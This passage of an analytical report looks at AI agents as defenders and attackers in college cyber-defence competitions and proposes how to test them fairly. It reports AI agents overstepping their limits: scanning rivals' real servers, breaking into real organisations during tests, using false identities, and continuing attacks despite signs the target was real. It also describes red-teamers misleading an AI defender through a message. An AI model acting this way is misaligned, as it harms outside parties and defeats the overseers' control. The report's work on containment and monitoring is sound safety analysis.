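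It also showed the attackers what the AI believed. It gave the wrong address for the red team's command-and-control server, and one of the backdoors it reported finding was the decoy.

At Qweary's suggestion, the red team replied that the address was wrong and hinted that the AI should look more closely at its own services and files. Just afterwards, another attacker took down the AI team's router. When the router came back, the agents slowly began restoring services, then started shutting them down again, apparently because they now thought the services were compromised. They eventually corrected this, but they lost a lot of time, and many services were slow to recover.

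The hint was partly true, because the red team did have better-hidden access elsewhere. A good defender would have investigated the files before turning anything off. The AI instead acted on its opponent's suggestion, which had arrived through a messaging system the agents seem to have trusted.

A fixed script could have taken down the router and timed the recovery, but it wouldn't have shown that the defenders caused part of the long outage themselves. It also couldn't have read the team's letter, noticed the mistaken address and exploited the mistake. The weakness was in how the agents decided what to accept as true, and nobody could have listed it among the planted flaws because the opening appeared only when the AI printed its letter.

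Students can also be talked into seeing an attack that isn't there, as when teams blamed the red team for a faulty F key. But an AI team may act on the mistake faster, because dozens of agents can change settings before anyone reconsiders. Magill, the former Central Florida captain, warns students not to adopt AI tools that run commands in the middle of a competition, because they "WILL" destroy the team's servers.

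The message may not have caused the shutdowns. The router failed at almost the same moment, and the agents might have mistaken the outage for a wider break-in. Qweary, who had proposed the message, had reason to think it worked.

With an AI defender, researchers could test whether the message had an effect by saving the network and the agents' notes just before the reply, then running 40 copies from that point. The agents would lose the router in every run but receive the message in only 20. If they shut down healthy services in 14 of the runs with the message and three of those without it, the message clearly made shutdowns more likely. Nobody could do this with students, who would remember the first attempt. It is therefore most useful to have a human attacker find a weakness like this and then use a script to measure how often it recurs.

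### Probing the red team's servers

The AI team also started scanning and probing the red team's real command-and-control servers. Qweary complained, the black team raised the problem, and the organizers talked to the AI team about the rules. The AI team stayed in the competition and finished fifth.

The usual penalty for attacking outside one's own network is immediate disqualification, and NCCDC tells teams to ask first if they aren't sure whether an action counts as offensive. Regions can vary the rules, and the organizers may have thought a warning was enough for scanning, but a student team would have had good reason to expect a harsher penalty.

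The leniency probably didn't lower any student team's ranking in the final. National rules bar exhibition teams from winning or being ranked, and a team with no full-time students presumably counts as one. When Dakota State University announced its victory at the 2026 final, it counted ten teams and left out the AI. So "seventh of 11" is best read as the place the AI's score would have earned.

Warning an AI team is a weak way to prevent a second offense, because an agent that forgot it was logging in to a server could also forget a rule when the system next summarized its memory. The organizers could instead run the defending agents on separate machines that can reach only their own team's network, and name a person who must stop them if they reach beyond it. They can't block all traffic from a blue team's network to the red team's servers, because the attackers' implants need that route.

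Such limits matter even more outside a contest. In July 2026, according to Cyber Daily, Anthropic admitted that several Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during hacking exercises. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests. At CCDC, the servers belonged to volunteers who found the episode amusing, but red team members have sometimes rented servers from commercial providers, which might object.

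### Unequal conditions

The AI team didn't play the same game as the students, even when it had the same servers and injects.

| Condition in 2026 | AI team | Student teams |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30–40 agents at the regional, up to 32 at the final | Up to eight people |
| Physical devices at the regional | Left out | Camera, thermal printer and industrial control panel |
| Use of Claude at the regional | Unlimited | $100 per team |
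| AI help at the final | Agents that could act on machines | Chat only, by Magill's account |
| Attackers at the final | Cowen and Anderson, who founded the national red team | Two to four per team |

Anthropic couldn't connect physical devices to its setup, and had left out the security cameras in 2025 for a similar reason. At the 2026 regional, the AI team therefore avoided the attack on the control panels. Students lost points if they unplugged their panels to escape it. How much this helped the AI team depends on how the organizers scored the missing devices, which Qweary doesn't explain.

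Comparing the number of agents with the number of students exaggerates the AI's advantage, since one confused agent can undo the work of several others. But some agents could answer injects while others repaired servers, which probably had a large effect on the score. Qweary believed that the AI team answered more injects at the regional than all the student teams combined. The orange team judged over half of the AI team's answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

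Even so, the AI may have done much better than the student teams on injects. If it answered 40 and the judges rejected 24, it would still have 16 good answers. If the eight student teams answered 36 between them, the average team submitted only 4.5, less than a third as many. That would help explain how the AI finished fifth while trailing most student teams in keeping services running and keeping attackers out.

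This trade would be worse for a real company. Larkfield's manager would have to read all 40 answers to find the 16 worth using, and might act on a bad one before noticing. Contest organizers can account for this by deducting points for an invented answer, so that sending one scores lower than sending nothing.

At the final, the AI team faced two unusually experienced attackers, but two was at the low end of the range for a team, so it is hard to know whether the AI team was under more pressure than the students. Magill describes AI agents swamping student teams by testing all their web applications at once, so the students were under pressure too.

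Student teams can attract special attention from attackers too. Magill's Central Florida team used AI to help write Red Baron, a program of about 30,000 lines that detects intruders on the team's machines. At both the regional and the final, the attackers prepared ways to break Red Baron and looked for it to identify the team. They told the students that they had expected some team to build such a tool and would have targeted it no matter whose it was.

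### How much weight the placings can bear

The four placings are good evidence that Claude could run an unfamiliar company network for a day or two under live attack without finishing last. At the national final, it outscored four of the ten best student teams. But rank depends on several skills, so the result doesn't show that Claude was better than those four teams at stopping intruders.

The placings also can't show whether AI defenders improved between 2025 and 2026. The move from sixth to fifth at the Western regional was only one place, and by 2026 the organizers had changed the network, the student teams were different, and the attackers had agents. In 2025 Anthropic thought Claude's services held up better under attack than the students' did, but in 2026 Qweary saw Claude's do worse than most. That doesn't necessarily mean Claude had become weaker, because the 2026 attackers had studied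 it.

The shared malware offers the fairest comparison between the AI and the student teams in the final. By Qweary's account, only one blue team escaped it, so the AI did about as well on that test as nine of the ten student teams. The comparison is crude, but it doesn't depend on who attacked the AI team or how much they wanted to beat it.

A red team leader could get more evidence of this kind by giving every team, human or AI, the same planned attacks for part of the event. In another part, scored separately, the attackers could exploit each team's particular weaknesses. For both parts, the leader should publish how many attackers each team faced and for how long. Drawing lots for the AI team's cell would also remove doubt about how it was assigned.

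The score should also record damage that defenders do to themselves. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a September study of an AI defender on live office and industrial networks, measures both this damage and how far the attacker got. Its system handles unmistakable signs of attack with fixed rules and leaves the harder cases to a language model. Ordinary software first reduces the raw logs to a short list of suspicious signs, a step that might also have kept the fish out of Claude's memory. The researchers included it because they found that the model couldn't defend the network without it.

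AI models have changed considerably since the April final. On November 9, Cisco announced that it had built Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was restricting in April, into a commercial product for testing companies' AI systems (Narcisi, 2026, *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*). That day Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, a publicly available version of the same model with stronger safeguards. The qualifiers in early 2027 will probably be the first chance to see how such models defend a network against CCDC volunteers.

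## Replacing the volunteers with an autonomous AI attacker

An AI model can now break into a hardened company network without human help, at least when nobody is defending it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, spent five months building a simulated network called Zero Energy, with no way in planted on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company until April.

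GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed and tested theories about the network, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier tests.

Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour to run. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, a 16-hour national final would cost about $175 for attacking one student team and about $1,750 for ten. The volunteers work for free, so this wouldn't save money, but a region that can't find enough attackers could probably afford it.

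A median run would take almost the whole final, but the networks students inherit are much weaker than Zero Energy. Volunteers get into those networks within minutes, and an AI attacker would probably be nearly as quick, though it is much harder to predict whether it would keep its access.

### A network with nobody defending it

AISI's conditions favored the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching. AISI had earlier said that its simulated networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, among other things. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, but it still had no defenders who could respond to the models.

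CCDC students change the network while the attacker is using it. Suppose an agent needs 40 minutes to work out a route from Larkfield Supply's web shop to its directory server, but after 30 minutes the students restore the web shop and change its password. The agent then has to start again. An agent that always succeeds on a static network might take far longer on this one, or never finish.

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% on its network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 52% on avoiding detection, against 51% for the older model, and it failed against fully hardened targets. A model that hides badly can still do well on an unwatched network, but it may struggle in a competition, where students looking for an intruder would have more chances to catch it.

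In an older experiment that did include opponents, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025, *Cybersecurity AI*) ran 23 matches in which two AI teams each defended one machine and attacked an identical one. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, so there were 46 results for each role.

| Result | Teams out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the other machine | 13 |
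| Defending agent fixed at least one weakness | 25 |
| Fixed a weakness and kept every service available | 11 |
| Did both and kept the attacker out | 7 |

The defenders appear to do better than the attackers if fixing one weakness counts as success (p = 0.0193), but the advantage disappears if they must also keep services running. CCDC students face the same problem, since they can break a server while securing it.

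These figures are a poor guide to what an AI attacker could do at CCDC in 2027. The matches lasted 15 minutes, the defending agents started with administrator access, and both sides used Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model than those available now. The researchers also didn't randomize the order of the agents or control how difficult the machines were. But unlike Zero Energy, the experiment had a defender who could take the attacker's opportunities away.

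### How criminals and spies use AI

An autonomous attacker would be more useful to students if they were likely to meet one at work. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 were used to write malware, but only 54 were used to help an attacker move between machines inside a network. Most of these attackers used AI as an assistant, as many of the volunteers did in 2026.

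The attackers Anthropic caught were shifting their use of AI toward the later stages of an attack. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. In a state-sponsored spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, Claude did most of the work, and the people behind it made only a few key decisions. An autonomous attacker at CCDC would therefore represent a small, though probably growing, group of real intruders. Anthropic could study only people it had caught using its own models, so these figures exclude attackers who run models on their own computers.

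Anthropic also found that the number of techniques an attacker used was a poor sign of skill. The least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. A CCDC organizer should therefore not judge an AI attacker by how many techniques it tries. An agent can work through a long list quickly, and ten failed techniques may teach students less than one successful technique they have to trace.

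### Which jobs could an agent take over?

Every team can face a copy of the same agent with the same instructions and budget, and the agent has no recruiting interest that might lead it to favor some students. However, copies of the same agent can progress at very different speeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of its median, although nobody was interfering. At a competition, one team might lose its directory server on Friday afternoon and another on Saturday by chance.

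Twelve successes in 12 runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. At that rate, the attacker might fail against two teams out of ten. A red team using agents would still need a common initial drop, and someone would have to check at midday whether any team's attacker was stuck.

There is less evidence on persistence. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that completed every stage of an attack on a real network, including setting up persistence. Booz Allen is a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, but the finding is plausible given AISI's results. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished the firm's test at first, and that cheap software for directing the models then closed the gap. An organizer therefore has to test the model and its software together, since a good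 model may fail with poor software.

Because students try to remove an attacker's access, an agent would have to maintain it as well as set it up. The closest thing to evidence from a real competition is Qweary's system at the 2026 final, but a person watched and corrected it. An agent could certainly keep checking its implants without taking breaks. A practice event would probably be most useful for finding out whether an agent could keep its access for a whole weekend without help.

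A person should control the pacing for now. An agent can follow a timetable, such as keeping quiet on Friday and destroying a server at 9:00 on Saturday. Recognizing that eight tired students have stopped learning is much harder, and an agent whose goal is to control their network has no reason to check. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent can do this. The red team leader could decide when to change the pace, based on what the judges see in the students' rooms, and then change the agent's instructions.

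Agents have a worse record on restraint than on the volunteers' other jobs. In simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks on other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so greater skill evidently doesn't guarantee better behavior.

The developers' safeguards may also cause the AI to refuse to attack if the organizer has only ordinary access. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI agreed to relax the safeguards for a competition, the organizer would have the attacker AISI tested, but also more responsibility for controlling it.

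An AI agent's main advantage is that its actions can be proved afterward, because software can record every command it sends and the reasoning it writes down. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic used such records in July 2026 to review 141,006 past test runs, finding six in which Claude had broken into real organizations. A CCDC weekend could not be reconstructed that way from the notes of 30 volunteers.

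The agent's written reasoning may not show what it understood. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), about a similar case, states that the institute couldn't be certain when an agent had understood that its actions were real. Judges should award points based on the recorded commands and the markers on the students' machines, and check the agent's own summary against them.

An agent could also draft the debrief and answer questions about it for weeks after the volunteers have gone back to work. Students might ask when the intruder first read their mail, or which of their changes slowed it down most. But students also come to meet people who attack systems for a living, and some find their first job that way. A volunteer should therefore check the agent's account, present it, and stay to talk with the students.

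Students might also try to trick an AI attacker by leaving a file that says a machine belongs to the organizers and is outside the competition. A volunteer would probably ignore the file, but an agent with strict instructions about its limits might leave the machine alone. Misleading an intruder is a legitimate defense, and the volunteers misled the AI defenders at the 2026 Western regional. Pretending that a machine is off limits is different, because it puts the agent at a disadvantage for obeying a safety rule. Organizers could forbid this trick and still allow other kinds of deception.

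### When a script is enough

Red teams can automate an attack without having a model make decisions. In *scripted attack emulation*, a script runs a fixed sequence of known techniques. Many scripts draw on ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. The Sandia attackers at CyberForce prepared scripts of this kind, while the professionals in the Czech exercise followed a written scenario by hand.

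| | Script | Autonomous agent | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on each team | The same steps | The same instructions, different routes | The same initial drop, then different attacks |
| When students close a route | Goes to the next step or stops | Looks for another route | Look for another route |
| Running it again later | Exactly the same | Similar, if the model is still available | Impossible |
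| Main risk | Students learn the list | It acts outside the competition | Uneven skill and attention |

Suppose a script tries the factory password on every team's web shop at 9:15. Larkfield's students changed theirs at 9:10, so the script records a failure and moves on. Its results cleanly measure which teams changed the password in time. An AI agent would respond to the same failure by looking for a flaw in the mail server. The students would get better practice, but the organizers could no longer compare them with a team whose agent had logged in with the factory password.

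For an event that mainly ranks teams, a script is therefore often the better choice. It particularly suits the Western invitational, where each volunteer had to cover four or more teams. An organizer could also have an AI model write the scripts beforehand, then test them on a copy of the network and run them without AI during the event. This would save much of the preparation and leave no agent to supervise. Students would still need volunteers or an agent for practice against an attacker who changes plans.

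### Tests that reached real companies

An organizer shouldn't run an autonomous attacker without reliable containment. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

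The disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. Its models hadn't needed to break out, because the machines in tests run with Irregular were accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic reports that the models used basic techniques, and that the two affected organizations it had contacted hadn't noticed the incidents. The earliest incident happened in April and went undiscovered for about three months.

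The three models behaved differently when they came across evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then reasoned that it wasn't. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though Anthropic thought it should have stopped sooner. This is mildly encouraging, but three isolated cases can't show that newer models are safer, and an organizer can't assume that the model they use will stop.

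AISI's own incident came to light on July 28. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools for a simulated attack. AISI found that an agent had acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, an agent used false identities to try to win someone's trust. The person refused to cooperate, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

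If each of ten agents at a competition had the same 8% chance of going astray, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 57%. The true risk at CCDC could be much lower, since the AISI cases came mostly from one model and one line of activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

That last detail should worry CCDC organizers, because a very good blue team can make an attacker's task nearly impossible. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking the rules, although some agents broke them even when they had a proper solution. If Larkfield's students close every route by Saturday morning, the agent attacking them may become the most likely of the ten to try something outside the competition, while the organizers are paying more attention to weaker teams.

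### The safeguards an organizer needs

Isolation has to cover the students' machines as well as the agent's. Even if the agent's own computer can reach only the ten student networks and the company supplying the model, an agent that takes control of Larkfield's mail server can use any internet connection that server has. The organizers need a barrier around the whole competition, with a short list of permitted outside sites for updates. Before the event, someone should try to get past this barrier from both the agent's computer and a student machine. A careful check of this kind could have revealed the connection that Anthropic and Irregular missed.

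The agent also needs an accurate description of its environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, which made real systems look like part of the exercise. CCDC instructions should list every permitted address and tell the agent to stop and ask about anything else. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions and short-lived passwords and keys that operators can easily revoke.

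One named person should be able to stop everything, and should have no other job while the agents are running. AISI ended all its runs within about an hour of the alert, which was a good response for an institute, but an hour is an eighth of a competition day. Stopping the agents isn't enough at CCDC, because their implants and scheduled attacks may continue without them. The organizers should practice shutting all of these down together, and should pause scoring for every team during a shutdown so that nobody hesitates over the effect on the ranking.

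Spending limits help control the agents as well as the budget. An agent normally costs $10 or $11 an hour, so one that spends $40 in an hour is doing something unusual, perhaps starting many copies of itself or repeating an attack that can't work. An hourly limit of $20 would pause the agent until someone had checked it. Every team's agent should have the same limit, and the organizers should record each pause, because a team has an easier time defending while the agent attacking it is paused.

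Full logs should include the agent's instructions, its output, and every command with its time. The agent must not be able to change or delete them. Someone also has to read the logs during the event. Anthropic had records of its incidents for months before it discovered the incidents, and AISI's alert came from general security monitoring because there was no live monitoring of the test itself. With ten agents working at once, software will have to do most of the reading and pass anything outside the permitted list to a person.

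According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only around October 1. By then it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designed the tests, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Such precautions are a lot to ask of volunteers, so a regional competition that a few faculty members run in their spare time shouldn't be the first to try an autonomous attacker. A practice event on the national organizers' own network would be a better place to start.

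### A fair comparison of three attackers

A trial could compare volunteers working by hand, volunteers with AI agents, and an autonomous agent. Each blue team would face all three on different days, so the organizers could compare the same team's results against each. They would build a new version of Larkfield's network for each day, with different weaknesses of about the same difficulty. Every team would get the same version on the same day, and software would place the same initial drop on each team's network.

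The organizers would draw lots to decide the order in which each team met the attackers and to divide the volunteers between the group with agents and the group without. Letting volunteers choose their group would spoil the comparison, as it did on the 2026 Western red team. A supervisor could stop the autonomous agent for safety but couldn't give it advice.

Neither the defenders nor the judges should know which attacker is active in each session. The organizers can tell the defenders in advance that some attackers may be AI, then keep the order secret until the trial ends. The trial can't include pranks, chat with the attackers or daily debriefs, because these would reveal which attacker it is. After each session, the defenders should guess which attacker they faced. With three possibilities, about a third would be right by chance. If most are right, they may have been reacting to what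 they thought they were facing.

Giving the volunteers and the AI agent equal time is easier than equalizing their effort. In a four-hour session, two volunteers put in eight hours of work between them, while an agent may run several programs at once without pausing. The simplest rule is to give all three the same four hours, without a lunch break, and publish the number of people and the cost of AI use beside the results, since a region deciding whether to replace its volunteers needs both figures.

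The organizers must also choose the main outcome before the trial starts. Otherwise they could measure several outcomes and report only the one that favored the attacker they preferred. A good choice would be the number of minutes the attacker controlled the directory server. Every five minutes, software would issue a new code that the attacker had to place on the server, so an old file wouldn't count as current access. The number of reports the attackers file would be a bad choice because AI agents can write so many.

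Secondary outcomes could include how long services were down, when the students noticed the intruder, and whether they could explain how it got in. The last measure matters because the attacker that does the most damage may not teach students the most. Each student could write a one-page account right after the session, and someone who didn't know which attacker the team had faced could check it against the logs. This design can't show which attacker teaches the most over a whole season, since every student faces all of them. That would take separate groups of teams, each practicing against one kind of attacker.

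### How many teams would have to agree?

Suppose ten teams each face both the volunteers and the autonomous agent, and the organizers record which attacker gave each team the worse result. A *sign test* gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the two attackers were equally strong. Each team's result would then be like a coin toss, so the ten results could form 1,024 equally likely patterns.

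In 11 of the 1,024 patterns, at least nine of the ten teams do worse against the volunteers, and in another 11, at least nine do worse against the agent. A split of nine to one or greater would therefore occur by luck about 2.1% of the time (p = 0.021), which passes the usual 5% threshold. A split of eight to two doesn't pass, because 112 patterns are at least that lopsided (p = 0.109).

Eight teams out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds, so organizers would do better to call the result suggestive and run the trial again than to announce a winner. Ties make the test even harder to pass. If one team does equally badly against both attackers, it drops out, and eight of the remaining nine must do worse against the same attacker for the result to be significant (p = 0.039).

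Comparing all three attackers with one another takes three tests, which makes it more likely that at least one will produce a striking result by chance. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by three, so all ten teams would have to agree, where nine would have been enough before. The organizers can avoid this stricter threshold by naming one main comparison in advance, such as volunteers against the autonomous agent, and treating the others as exploratory.

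The order of the sessions can also bias the comparison. Larkfield's students may change the default passwords in five minutes on the second day instead of 30 because they learned to on the first. They may also be tired. If every team faced the volunteers first, improvement from practice would make the agent look weaker than it was. Having five teams face the volunteers first and five face the agent first removes this bias.

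It doesn't remove the noise, however. If practice helped so much that every team did better on its second day, five teams would do worse against the volunteers and five against the agent. The sign test would show a tie, even if one attacker was considerably stronger. A practice session beforehand would let the largest improvement happen before the first day. The organizers could also plan a second analysis that compares the size of the change between days in the two groups. With three attackers there are six possible orders, so 12 teams would be more convenient than ten.

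Pooling several events makes a moderate difference much easier to detect. The last column of the table shows the chance that the trial would pass the 5% threshold if one attacker really is harder for 80% of teams.

| Teams | Teams that must do worse against the same attacker | p-value | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 (90%) | 0.021 | 38% |
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 0.041 | 80% |
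| 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.043 | 94% |
| 90 | 55 (61%) | 0.045 | Over 99% |

With ten teams, the trial would probably miss even this large a difference. Three regions with ten teams each would almost certainly detect it. The regions would need to use the same rules, main outcome and version of the agent, but their networks could differ because each team is compared only with itself. They should also agree to publish every region's result, including any that shows no difference.

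Pooled teams aren't completely independent. If one region has weak volunteers or sets up its agent badly, all ten of its teams may find the same attacker harder, so the organizers should also show each region's results separately. A stricter test would count each region as one result, based on which attacker most of its teams found harder. If all nine regions took part, eight would have to agree.
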